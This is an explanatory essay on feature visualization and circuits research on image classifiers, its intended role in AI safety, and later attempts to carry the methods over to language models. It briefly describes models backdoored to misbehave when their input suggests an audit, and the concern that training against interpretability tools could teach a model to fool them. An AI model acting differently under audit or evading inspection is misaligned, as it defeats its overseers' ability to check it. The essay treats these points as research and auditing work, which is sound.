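# Feature visualization and early circuits research on image classifiers (2015 to 2020) as AI safety research

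## Image classifiers and the safety case for looking inside them

Feature visualization is a way to find out what a single unit in a neural network responds to, by using optimization to produce the image that activates the unit most strongly. In circuits research, researchers also examine the numerical connections between units to work out how the network arrives at its answer. A small group of researchers around Chris Olah developed both methods between 2015 and 2020, first at Google and then at OpenAI, almost entirely on networks that sort photographs into categories. Some of them hoped the work would eventually help with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems far more capable than any at the time.

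Whether that hope was reasonable depends on what the researchers found and how much of it still held when the field later moved to language models. An image classifier receives a photograph and returns a label such as "Labrador retriever". It makes no plans and uses no language, and when it fails, it returns the wrong label. People who worry about advanced AI mostly worry about systems that act in the world and might mislead their operators. It isn't obvious that studying the inside of an image classifier could teach anyone something useful about those systems.

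### What an image classifier computes

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (a colour image needs three such grids, for red, green and blue). A convolutional network processes the grid in layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. If the total is negative, the network replaces it with zero, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The result is the filter's activation at that position. The network then moves the filter to another patch and repeats the calculation with the same weights.

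Suppose a filter is three pixels wide and three high, with the weights −1, 0 and 1 in every row and a bias of −1. Let 0 stand for black and 1 for white. Here is what the filter makes of four patches, each with three identical rows:

| Each row of the patch | Weighted sum | With the bias | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 (dark left, bright right) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 (bright all over) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
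| 1, 0, 0 (bright left, dark right) | −3 | −4 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 (a faint edge) | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |

So this filter detects a vertical edge with the dark side on the left. Its output is zero for a bright patch without an edge and for the reversed edge. The faint edge shows that the bias sets how much contrast the filter needs to respond.

Researchers call one filter's output, across all positions, a neuron. Neurons in the next layer do the same arithmetic on the first layer's activations instead of on pixels, which is how a network can get from edges to shapes and from shapes to objects. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a car neuron that takes input from wheel neurons and responds to wheels below the car. The weights are set by a training procedure, not by hand. It repeatedly compares the network's outputs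 with the correct labels and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Researchers can inspect every number in the trained network, but nobody has written down the method it uses to classify images.

Most of the research used a network called InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it at Google for the 2014 ImageNet challenge and named it GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). The challenge supplied about 1.2 million labelled training photographs from the large ImageNet collection. They were sorted into 1,000 categories, including some that most people could not tell apart, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the network's top five predictions. The winning entry was wrong on 6.67% of images, but it averaged the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each image.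 A single network using one crop was wrong on 10.07%, which is closer to the performance of the network that interpretability researchers studied.

InceptionV1 has 22 layers with weights. The first has 64 filters, each seven pixels square, which step across the image two pixels at a time. In deeper layers, the grid of positions gets coarser and the neurons more numerous. Nine modules make up most of the depth, and each runs filters of several sizes side by side and stacks their outputs. The interpretability papers give these modules names like "mixed4d", which has 528 neurons on a grid of 14 by 14 positions, so a single photograph produces over 100,000 activations there. At the end, the network averages each neuron's activations in the last module over the whole image and uses those averages to compute a score for every category.

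InceptionV1 was a small network for its time. It has about 7 million weights, against 60 million for AlexNet, the 2012 winner, and 138 million for VGG-19, its 2014 rival, according to *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), a survey of deep learning. It has roughly 10,000 neurons, few enough for a handful of people to look at every one. Its neurons also seemed unusually meaningful, which Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) gave as their reason for using it in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They did not yet know why its neurons were like this. Much of the evidence that follows therefore comes from a network that the researchers picked partly because their methods worked well on it.

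### The people and their motives

According to Google's blog post *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), early attempts at Google to visualize what networks detect produced psychedelic pictures in 2015, and the company released the code as DeepDream, which started a small art movement. Olah, then at the research group Google Brain, and colleagues including Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert kept studying what networks detect. In 2017 they applied the technique to individual neurons, and in 2018 they tried to connect those neurons to the network's decisions. They also released Lucid, a software library that let anyone make the same kind of image.

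Olah later moved to OpenAI, where he led an interpretability team called Clarity. The team's essay *Zoom In* (2020) set out the idea of a circuit and began a series of articles that tried to go through InceptionV1 piece by piece. At the end of 2020, Olah left to help start Anthropic. Amodei recounts that the founders made interpretability central to the company's direction and applied it to language models. This more or less ended the period in which image classifiers were the main object of study.

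Nearly all the major results appeared in *Distill*, an online journal that Olah helped to found. Machine learning researchers are rewarded for conference papers that beat the previous best score on a benchmark, and a careful description of what forty neurons do doesn't improve a benchmark score. *Distill* published such work in a peer-reviewed form that other academics could cite, with the interactive diagrams it needed.

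A good part of the groundwork for this research was not safety research, in the sense of work prompted by worry about advanced AI. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced the basic optimization technique in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They wanted to compare what different kinds of network had learned from handwritten digits and small patches of natural scenes, and they hoped to help their field understand how and why deep networks work. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus found it scientifically unsatisfying that nobody could explain the networks' success. They also complained that without understanding, people could improve models only by trial and error.

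In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues at MIT measured how closely each neuron's activations lined up with the outlines of labelled things in photographs, across 1,197 visual concepts from colours to whole scenes. They then replaced the 256 neurons in a layer of AlexNet with random mixtures of those neurons, without losing any information. The number of distinct concepts that matched some unit fell by 80%. This suggests that individual neurons in that layer mean more than arbitrary combinations of them do, which is important for anyone who proposes to read a network neuron by neuron. Nothing in the paper suggests that the researchers had AI risk in mind.

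Olah was already thinking about AI safety a year after DeepDream, when he was joint first author, with Amodei, of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). This widely read paper tried to turn worries about AI accidents into experiments that people could run on the systems of the day. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to save time, or switch off its own camera so that it sees no mess. The paper sets out five problems, including unwanted side effects and the gaming of a reward signal. Olah's own specialty, understanding the inside of a network, gets only a single line outside those five, under "transparency", in a list of related topics near the end that also includes privacy and fairness.

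Two years later, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* made the connection explicit. It thanks Amodei, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and several others for conversations about how interpretability relates to safety, and its closing sentence looks forward to "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems". Its opening paragraph also mentions detecting bias and scientific curiosity. The motives seem to have been mixed throughout. In 2019, Olah wrote that he was probably driven more by aesthetics than by optimism.

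If people with no interest in AI risk would have made the same discoveries at about the same time, the findings would be no less true or useful, and they may still help alignment. But they would not be much evidence that it was worth working on alignment so early.

### Four routes from interpretability to safety

For several years the safety argument existed mainly in conversation. The fullest early statement is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, in which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2019) wrote up what he had understood from long discussions with Olah and warned that it was his own interpretation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly whatever people can.) Olah commented under the post that the account was pretty accurate, but that whatever seemed new in it belonged to a wider community around *Distill*, whose members did not all share his opinions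 about safety.

Hubinger lists four ways in which interpretability might help, in what he took to be Olah's order of importance.

The top one is auditing. Before releasing a system, its developers would examine what it had learned, and if they found something dangerous they would discard it and train another. Olah called this a "mulligan", the golfer's term for a free second shot. The Clarity team was already practising by looking for planted faults, in what it called an auditing game. Hubinger says the argument holds only if the system is not actively trying to deceive the tools. Within that limit, an imperfect audit can still be useful. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Olah described a series of fallback positions. Ideally, one would understand everything in a powerful system. Failing that,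 one might understand enough of it to tell whether it was being manipulative at a given moment. If even that proved too hard, tools that caught problems only some of the time would still give society some idea of how common such problems were becoming as systems grew stronger.

Deliberate design is a more ambitious hope, because it concerns the habits of a whole field. Machine learning researchers mostly try things and keep what raises the score. With better tools, they might build a model knowing why each part was there, and so have a better idea of where it would fail. Olah also expected a less direct benefit. If it became normal to understand models partly, people would start to notice how much they did not understand. He compared them to someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood and may not worry about a bigger pile. After watching an engineer calculate the loads, that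 person would be alarmed by a bridge built without calculations.

A third possibility is to give feedback on a model's reasoning as well as its answers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already raised this idea, noting that a model may reach acceptable answers in a way that would cause harm elsewhere, and that people who judge only the answers will have nothing to correct. Discrimination, for example, can be too subtle to show in any single output. Interpretability methods use the same kind of calculation as the network, so in principle training can include their results in its objective and adjust the weights until the internals also look right.

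The same article includes a parenthetical warning that training a model to look good in an interface "may lead to the model fooling us". If the penalty in training depends on what a visualization displays, training can lower it by making the network compute something better or by making it compute the same thing in a form the visualization misses. Nothing in the procedure favours the first outcome over the second, and the second would leave the developers with a visualization they could no longer rely on. Auditing seems to carry a weaker version of this risk, since a company that retrains until a model passes is also selecting for whatever passes.

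The last item on the list is what Olah called microscope AI. Most plans for advanced AI assume an agent, which acts, or an oracle, which answers questions. A microscope would do neither. Researchers would train a network to predict some large body of data, then examine its internals to study what it had learned, and people would decide how to use that knowledge. Hubinger explains the difference with Google Translate, which is ordinarily used as an oracle that takes a sentence and returns a translation. The microscope version would be an interface showing everything the system had learned about languages in order to translate. Nick Cammarata, a member of the Clarity team, came up with the name, and Olah traced the thinking behind it to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen.

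This approach appeals on safety grounds because a system that only predicts, and whose outputs nobody acts on, has fewer ways to do harm than one that pursues rewards in the world. One commenter objected that someone must first train a very capable predictor to use as a microscope, and that this training must also be safe. Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, reviewed the post about a year later and proposed the board game Go as a test case. Go programs were by then far stronger than any human, and players had learned a great deal from the programs' moves. As far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything about Go from looking inside the programs, but he was not sure whether this was because nobody had tried. Olah never relied heavily on this route. He expected microscopes to lose to agents in any straightforward competition, and put most of his hope in the other three routes.

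All four rest on the belief that a really thorough understanding of a large network is possible. By Hubinger's account, Olah differed from many people in AI safety on this point. He compared the task to decompiling, which turns a program's machine code back into something a programmer can read. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but it would be readable and faithful. Asked what "faithful" meant, Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team offered a working definition: replacing the original network with the interpretable version should not change its final accuracy. That is a much stricter standard than most explanations of neural networks try to meet, since they approximate what the network does in particular cases. Goh added that the team was attempting this on "a fairly sophisticated vision model".

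This is the best reason to have started with image classifiers. If the belief was wrong, researchers could find out with little effort by studying a network with 10,000 neurons and recognizable subject matter. Failure there would have been quite informative, though success would not prove that the approach would work on larger systems, let alone on ones that plan or deceive.

### Whether such research speeds up AI

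Understanding how networks work can help people build better ones, which might worry anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast for safety to keep up. Hubinger raises this concern about Olah's view and answers that the research probably does speed up AI progress to some extent.

The defence is that any large speed-up from interpretability would come with a safety benefit. If design based on understanding turns out to beat automated trial and error, progress speeds up, but the field also shifts towards building systems that people understand, which should be easier to align. If trial and error continues to work better, interpretability adds little speed and can still be used for auditing. Olah was willing to bet that the benefits outweighed the harms.

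Raemon, a commenter on the post, found a weakness in this argument. Researchers might reach a point where they understand enough to build something powerful but not enough to make it safe. If blind search could never produce general intelligence but partly understood design could, interpretability would have provided the understanding needed to build it. Hubinger thought this unlikely, because evolution produced general intelligence by blind search and opaque methods were already doing very well.

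Olah added a more empirical argument. He thought interpretability was so far from competing with ordinary methods of improving models that it would help safety well before it helped anyone build stronger models, and he would be more cautious if that stopped being true. In InceptionV1, for example, his team had found a cluster of neurons that deal with the curvature of three-dimensional surfaces, and had concluded that adding neurons there might improve how well the network recognized shape. Meanwhile, other people added layers, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results.

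The record up to 2020 mostly supports his view, with one clear exception. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used their visualizations to find faults in the early layers of the 2012 ImageNet winner. They shrank its first filters from eleven pixels to seven, halved the step between positions, and got a more accurate classifier. Visualization played no comparable role in the design of InceptionV1. Szegedy and colleagues began with a theoretical argument about sparse networks, tuned the design until it worked, and admitted they could not be sure the theory had contributed to its success. AI also kept advancing afterwards without researchers first understanding the models. Years later, Amodei wrote that AI as a whole was well ahead of interpretability and still advancing very quickly.

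Researchers' incentives could change the balance. Olah had asked machine learning researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and nearly all said they wanted to use it to learn how to improve their models. He concluded that once this was possible, the field would grow much faster and also begin to add to capabilities.

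## Feature visualization: making the image that most excites a neuron

Each of the four routes to safety requires a way to find out what a part of a network responds to. Feature visualization does this with the optimization methods used in training, but it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead.

Feature visualization begins with an image of random noise. A program runs the image through the trained network, reads the chosen neuron's activation and computes the gradient, which is how much the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The program then adjusts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation. It repeats these steps with the new image, often thousands of times.

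The vertical-edge filter described earlier, with weights −1, 0 and 1 in every row and a bias of −1, is simple enough to do by hand. As long as its activation is above zero, its gradient is just its weights, so each step darkens the left column, brightens the right one and leaves the middle alone. Here the steps are 0.1 in size, and no pixel can go below 0 or above 1:

| Step | Each row of the patch | Activation |
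|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0, 0.5, 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 2 |

The result is an edge with the dark side on the left, which is the pattern the filter detects. The middle column stays grey because the filter gives it zero weight. For a neuron deep in the network, the gradient depends on the image, so the program has to recompute it at every step, working backwards through the layers.

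### What to maximize

The technique was eight years old when Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, set out the main choices of target and a recipe that worked well on InceptionV1. If a(x, y, z) is the activation of neuron z at position x, y in some layer, the choices are:

| Target | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| A neuron at one position | a(x, y, z) |
| A neuron at every position (a channel) | the sum of a(x, y, z) over all x and y |
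| A whole layer | the sum of a(x, y, z)² over all x, y and z |
| A category, such as "banana" | S(c), the network's score for category c |

Most of the pictures in the article come from maximizing one neuron at every position. The same procedure works for a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. It can also minimize a neuron's activation. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* shows a neuron in layer mixed4d that responds most to wheels and has its lowest activation for an image with something like eyes in it.

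DeepDream uses the whole-layer target. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) usually started from a photograph instead of noise. The target squares each neuron's activation a, and the slope of a² is 2a, so the neurons that already respond most get the biggest push. If a cloud looks faintly like a bird, the first step makes it more like a bird, the bird neurons respond more strongly, and the next step pushes harder. The network had been trained mostly on pictures of animals, so animals kept appearing in the sky. The resulting images give a sense of how abstract a layer is, but they don't show what any particular neuron does.

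For categories, the score is a better target than the probability. The network turns its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

P(c) = exp S(c) / (the sum of exp S over all categories)

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, pointed out that a category's probability, P(c), can rise without any change in its score, S(c), if the other scores fall. Suppose there are three categories, with scores of 2 for "banana" and 1 for each of the others. The probability of "banana" is about 58%. If the other two scores fall to −3, it rises to about 99%, though the image is no more like a banana. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximizing each quantity and got poor pictures from probabilities. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did too, but were less sure why, and suggested that softmax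 might simply be hard to optimize through.

### Why the first attempts gave noise

On its own, the procedure produces something close to television static. The image activates the neuron very strongly and may contain traces of a recognizable object, but fine, meaningless patterns cover most of it. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered in ways a person would barely notice but that make a classifier give the wrong label.

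Part of the cause is how the filters move across the image. InceptionV1's first filters are seven pixels wide and move two pixels at a time, so the pixels along any row alternately fall under four filter positions and three. In two dimensions, each pixel falls under 16, 12 or 9 positions. A pixel under more positions has more ways to affect the neuron, so its gradient tends to be larger. The gradient therefore has a checkerboard pattern, which can build up in the image over thousands of optimization steps. Pooling layers add to the problem. Many of them pass on only the largest of several neighbouring activations, so the gradient flows back only to the pixels behind that one. *Feature Visualization* gives this as an important part of the explanation but says the rest was unclear.

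Most research on the method has focused on suppressing the noise. One approach is to penalize it directly, either by subtracting total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ, from the target or by blurring the image slightly at every step. Both work, but they also remove some real detail, because an edge is a sharp difference between neighbouring pixels too.

A gentler method is to randomly shift the image by a few pixels, rotate it slightly or resize it before each step. A checkerboard excites the neuron only when it lines up with the filters, and a one-pixel shift spoils the alignment, so its contributions tend to cancel out over many steps. A shape such as a dog's ear can still excite the neuron after a small shift.

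The 2017 article's biggest technical contribution was to have the program adjust an image's Fourier representation instead of its pixels. This representation describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Real photographs have much stronger broad waves than fine ones, so the program stores the strength of each wave as c = s × u, where s is the typical strength of such a wave and u is the number that the optimizer adjusts. In plain gradient ascent, a step then changes c in proportion to s². If a fine wave is typically a tenth as strong as a broad one, it grows a hundred times more slowly for the same gradient. The program treats colours in a similar way, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together.

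In principle, the program can still produce any image after this change, and each image still produces the same activations. The change only affects which direction counts as steepest, and so which of many possible solutions the program reaches first. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether it just made the search faster or also steered it towards more natural images. Their final recipe combined it with random transformations at each of 2,560 steps. The program padded the image by 16 pixels, then randomly shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

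They used this recipe to make an image for every neuron in the main layers of InceptionV1. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the blog post announcing the article, describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures to patterns to parts of objects.

### Causes, correlates and the price of realism

A much easier way to find out what excites a neuron is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those with the highest activation. Researchers argued for optimization because it separates what causes a neuron to respond from what often appears alongside it. If the top photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball, the neuron might respond to the dog, the ball or both. An image built from noise should contain only what raises the activation.

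In *Inceptionism*, for example, Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images of dumbbells, and the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached. The researchers guessed that the network had never seen a dumbbell without someone holding it. Photographs of weightlifters would not have revealed that the network had learned the arm as part of the dumbbell, since the arm would have looked like part of the scene. This is the kind of discovery an auditor hopes to make, because the images showed that the network had learned something other than what its builders intended.

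The argument gets weaker as the images get more realistic. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, produced by far the most lifelike pictures of the time by using a second network, a generator, that turns a list of numbers (a code) into an image. They had taken a generator trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs, and they optimized the code y instead of the pixels:

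maximize h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

Here G(y) is the generator's image, h is the neuron's activation, and the last term, with λ set to 0.005, keeps the code y small. The search can only reach images the generator can produce, which largely rules out static.

They also illustrated the argument from causes with a lawn-mower neuron. A photograph of a lawn mower on grass doesn't show whether the neuron responds to the grass. If a synthesized image for the neuron also contains grass, they wrote, one can be more confident that it does. But their generator had learned from photographs in which lawn mowers presumably stood on grass, so it may have added grass even if the neuron doesn't respond to it. The inference is much safer for an image made with only jitter and a Fourier basis, which contain no information about lawns.

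Nguyen and colleagues had evidence that the overall structure in their pictures came from the network under study rather than the generator. Still, they found no correlation between how strongly an image excited a neuron and how recognizable it was, and they chose their settings by looking for the best pictures. Image quality also fell when the network's design differed from the one the generator had learned to invert. Images were worse for InceptionV1 than for the original network, and worse still for ResNet, a newer design. The networks' depth might also explain this, but a reader can't easily tell whether a vague image is due to the neuron or the generator.

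*Feature Visualization* therefore places the methods on a spectrum, from no constraint, which produces noise, to allowing only real photographs, which brings back the problem of the dog and the tennis ball. Olah and his co-authors chose a point nearer the noisy end, accepting stranger pictures so that they could know where the pictures came from.

### The dog-fur neuron

Even a faithful image can mislead, because it shows only one of the things that excite the neuron. For example, ordinary optimization for neuron 143 in layer mixed4a produces an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, and a reasonable person would conclude that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads.

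To check, the researchers generated several images at once and rewarded them for being different. They needed a measure of difference that ignored position, since otherwise the program could satisfy it by moving the same dog's head to another corner. They borrowed one from research on copying artistic styles. For each image, the program computes a table called a Gram matrix, with one entry for every pair of neurons i and j in a layer:

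G(i, j) = the sum over all x and y of a(x, y, i) × a(x, y, j)

An entry is large when two neurons respond strongly in the same places. Because the sum runs over every position, the table records which features occur together but not where. The program then treats each table as one long list of numbers and compares the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The diversity term is

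D = −(the sum of cos(G, G′) over all pairs of different images)

and the program maximizes D together with the neuron's activation.

For neuron 143, some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, so neither the eyes nor the shape of the head could be essential. The images shared the texture of fur. The researchers then looked at the photographs that excited the neuron, which broadly confirmed the new explanation. One showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

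The first image suggested a wrong answer, the varied images suggested a better one, and ordinary photographs confirmed it. This gives optimization a more modest role than the argument about causes implies. The diversity term also has faults. It can add irrelevant details, such as eyes, just to make the images differ, and it doesn't divide things up as a person would. For a neuron that responds to balls, it mixes features of different sports instead of showing a football and then a golf ball. It also revealed some neurons, such as one that responds to cats, foxes and cars, for which no single explanation seemed possible. Researchers only later measured how much any of these images helps a person predict a neuron's behaviour.

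### From pixels to words

The methods that made these images depend on making small changes to pixel colors. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so its input can't change gradually from "green" to "red". The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a program can adjust smoothly, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any token.

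Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, measured how bad this is in BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018 with a list of 30,522 tokens. They optimized a one-word input for each of 924 neurons and let it take any value. The optimized inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron averaged 1.3. However, the inputs' average cosine similarity to the closest real word was only 0.12, lower than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit" in BERT. Baeumel and colleagues concluded that real words capture only about 3% of what a neuron can do, so explaining neurons with words is unfaithful. The optimized inputs could also be the textual version of static. BERT never receives such inputs in use, so a neuron's response to them may be poor evidence of what it normally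 does.

Another method, the Gumbel-softmax trick, feeds the model a weighted mixture of all tokens at each position and gradually concentrates the weight until one token is left. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) used it on a small model and found text that excited neurons more than anything in a large collection of real sentences.

Feature visualization mostly failed on BERT. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) started the procedure from one of the ten real sentences that most excited a neuron. It sometimes improved on that sentence, but often it could not get back to the starting activation. To see why, they let it change only one word. In one run the best word was "hands", but "hands" had a very low weight in the mixture, and the procedure discarded it before settling on word fragments that barely excited the neuron.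 In another case the best word was "for", and the words with the most similar embeddings did almost nothing. If a neuron responds to one word but not to words with similar embeddings, there is no gradient to lead the procedure to that word.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, gave up on smooth changes. They adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that other researchers had developed to find text that defeats a chatbot's safety training. It uses the gradient only as a hint about which tokens might be worth swapping in, then tries the swaps and keeps the best. Left to itself, this produces gibberish, so they added a penalty much like those for images. For a text t, their program maximizes

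L(t) = f(t) − λ × (the average of −log p over the tokens of t)

where f(t) is the activation and p is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Predictable text gets a small penalty. Because no single λ suits every neuron, the program keeps a population of eight texts, each with its own λ, and lets them compete over 300 rounds.

They tested the method on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion weights. One neuron in layer 10 responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". It also responded to misspellings such as "exmaple" and to combinations such as "ie for example", which hardly anyone would find by searching real text. At comparable levels of fluency, the generated texts excited this neuron somewhat more than the best examples from 500 million tokens of real text. But the maximum activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60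 runs with different random starts, and below about 5 the neuron also responded to many unrelated things. They could not explain what a neuron in layer 3 responded to. When they targeted random directions instead of neurons and required fluent text, searching real text did slightly better than optimization.

Later work mostly replaced neurons with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Each feature is more likely than a neuron to have a single meaning. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) used 205 such features from two open models. Thompson's method and two improved versions of it activated about 95% of these features more strongly than the strongest example from real text did, counting only reasonably fluent output. *ContextBench* also corrected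 a misleading label for a feature that turned out to respond mostly to the number "1".

The same study also tested the method on a task closer to safety, recovering the secret trigger from models trained to misbehave when it appears in their input. Optimizing for the bad output found a one-token password in about 5% of attempts and never found a longer one, presumably because getting half a password right doesn't make the bad output more likely. Another model gave wrong answers whenever its input suggested an audit. For this one, the researchers used labelled examples to find an internal direction that marked the trigger, and optimized for that direction. The resulting texts set off the behaviour nearly every time. So the method can work very well for someone who already knows what to optimize for inside the model, which an auditor usually doesn't know.

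Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, studied why the search gets stuck. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the tokens that the gradient ranked highest were hardly more likely to be improvements than lower-ranked ones, although the few very large improvements tended to be near the top. Runs from the same starting text also gave quite different results. Their own method starts from several texts to which the model assigns high probability and develops them separately. It beat GCG on 70% of 486 features and Thompson's method on 79%.

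They also questioned whether the texts need to be fluent. Three people rated how clearly the generated texts for 60 features showed what each feature was about, and adding a fluency penalty made no significant difference. Texts with higher activations tended to be clearer, even when they were gibberish. This is nearly the opposite of what happened in image models, where unconstrained optimization produced high activations but uninformative images. This may be partly because a search over real tokens is already constrained, since every token in the result is one the model was trained on.

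Learned priors were also in use again by late 2026. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, to take a direction in the original model's activations and write text that excites it. They rewarded the copy according to the cosine similarity between that direction and the original model's activations on the new text. On activations from passages the trained copy had never seen, one attempt reached a similarity of 0.80 and the best of 64 reached 0.87, compared with 0.60 for the best match in 10 million tokens of real text. GCG and Thompson's method did worse, even with 82 and 280 times as much computing time per direction, respectively. Researchers can check each text by running it through the original model, which they can't do with a written description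 of a direction.

This is the strongest evidence that the idea transfers to language, nine years after it worked on InceptionV1, but generated text still doesn't replace real examples. With eight attempts per feature, the writer activated 89% of 512 sparse-autoencoder features but beat the best real example on only about 31%. It had particular trouble with features for position and layout, such as lists and tables. When another model described each feature from the generated texts, its descriptions matched 38% of the real passages that activated the feature, against 71% for descriptions written from real examples. De Schamphelaere and colleagues blame a lack of variety. Eight generated texts for a feature amounted to only about two distinct ones, because training rewards the single strongest text. They suggest adding a diversity term.

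## Testing whether the images explain what a neuron does

The researchers formed a guess about the dog-fur neuron from the generated images and checked it against photographs. More generally, someone who understands a neuron should be able to predict how it will respond to new photographs. Until 2020, apparently nobody had measured how well feature visualizations help people make such predictions for neurons inside a network.

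### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether such images help people predict a neuron's response. In each trial, a participant saw two ImageNet photographs and had to say which one excited a particular InceptionV1 neuron very strongly and which hardly excited it at all. In some trials, the participant could consult nine feature visualizations that strongly excited the neuron and nine that had the opposite effect, all made with the 2017 method. In others, the reference images were photographs instead. A third group of trials had no reference images.

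Without help, people did little better than chance, which is 50%. The other results, with margins of two standard errors, were:

| Help given | First experiment (10 people) | Second experiment (23 people) | Second experiment, one exciting image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 82 ± 4% | 72 ± 4% | 65 ± 5% |
| Photographs | 92 ± 2% | 91 ± 3% | 73 ± 4% |

The generated images contain quite a lot of information about how a neuron responds to real photographs. But people did better with photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, in every version of the test. They were also more confident with photographs and answered almost four seconds faster. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. It also made little difference whether the neurons were chosen at random or picked by Olah's group as especially interpretable, which is some reassurance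 that the published examples were not unusually favorable.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage as aids because the questions are also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reasonably answer that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. A more serious limitation is that the test can't show whether feature visualization separates causes from correlates. A participant who wrongly concludes that a dog neuron responds to tennis balls will still pick the right photograph if dogs and tennis balls usually appear together. The test also used only photographs from the two extremes of a neuron's range, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to what people would achieve on ordinary images.

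### Covering part of a photograph

Reviewers and audiences raised the question of causes, so the same group designed a second test, described in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a plain square covering part of it. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the neuron more. For example, if the photograph shows a dog with a tennis ball, someone who knows that the neuron responds to dogs should realize that covering the ball will make little difference.

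Fifty people recruited online did the test with each kind of help, and the two lead researchers did all of the versions themselves:

| Help given | Online participants | Lead researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 68 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% |
| Photographs | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% |
| Five photographs and four visualizations | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% |
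| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% |

The paper reports 68% for feature visualizations in its abstract and 67% in its results section. Every kind of help was better than none, but no kind was significantly better than another. A person could get about 63% by ignoring the neuron and always choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible. Feature visualizations therefore beat this strategy by only four or five percentage points.

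This result is disappointing for the method because the test measured what it was supposed to do best. The advantage may still exist, though. A fixed-size square is a crude way to remove a feature, since it may cover only part of the dog or some of the ball as well. For most neurons, people also scored only a little above chance whatever help they had, which makes real differences between the kinds of help hard to detect.

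### Comparing activations layer by layer

One possible reason for the weak results is that the network processes these strange images differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this directly, without human participants, in *Don't trust your eyes*. They made a visualization for each of InceptionV1's output categories, where it is clear what the image should represent, and compared the activations it produced in every layer with those that photographs produce.

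Their measure was the Spearman correlation, which ranks the activations in a layer from highest to lowest for each of two images and measures how similar the two rankings are. Even unrelated photographs have something in common, and two photographs of cats are far from identical, so the researchers scaled the result for each layer:

score = (V − D) / (S − D)

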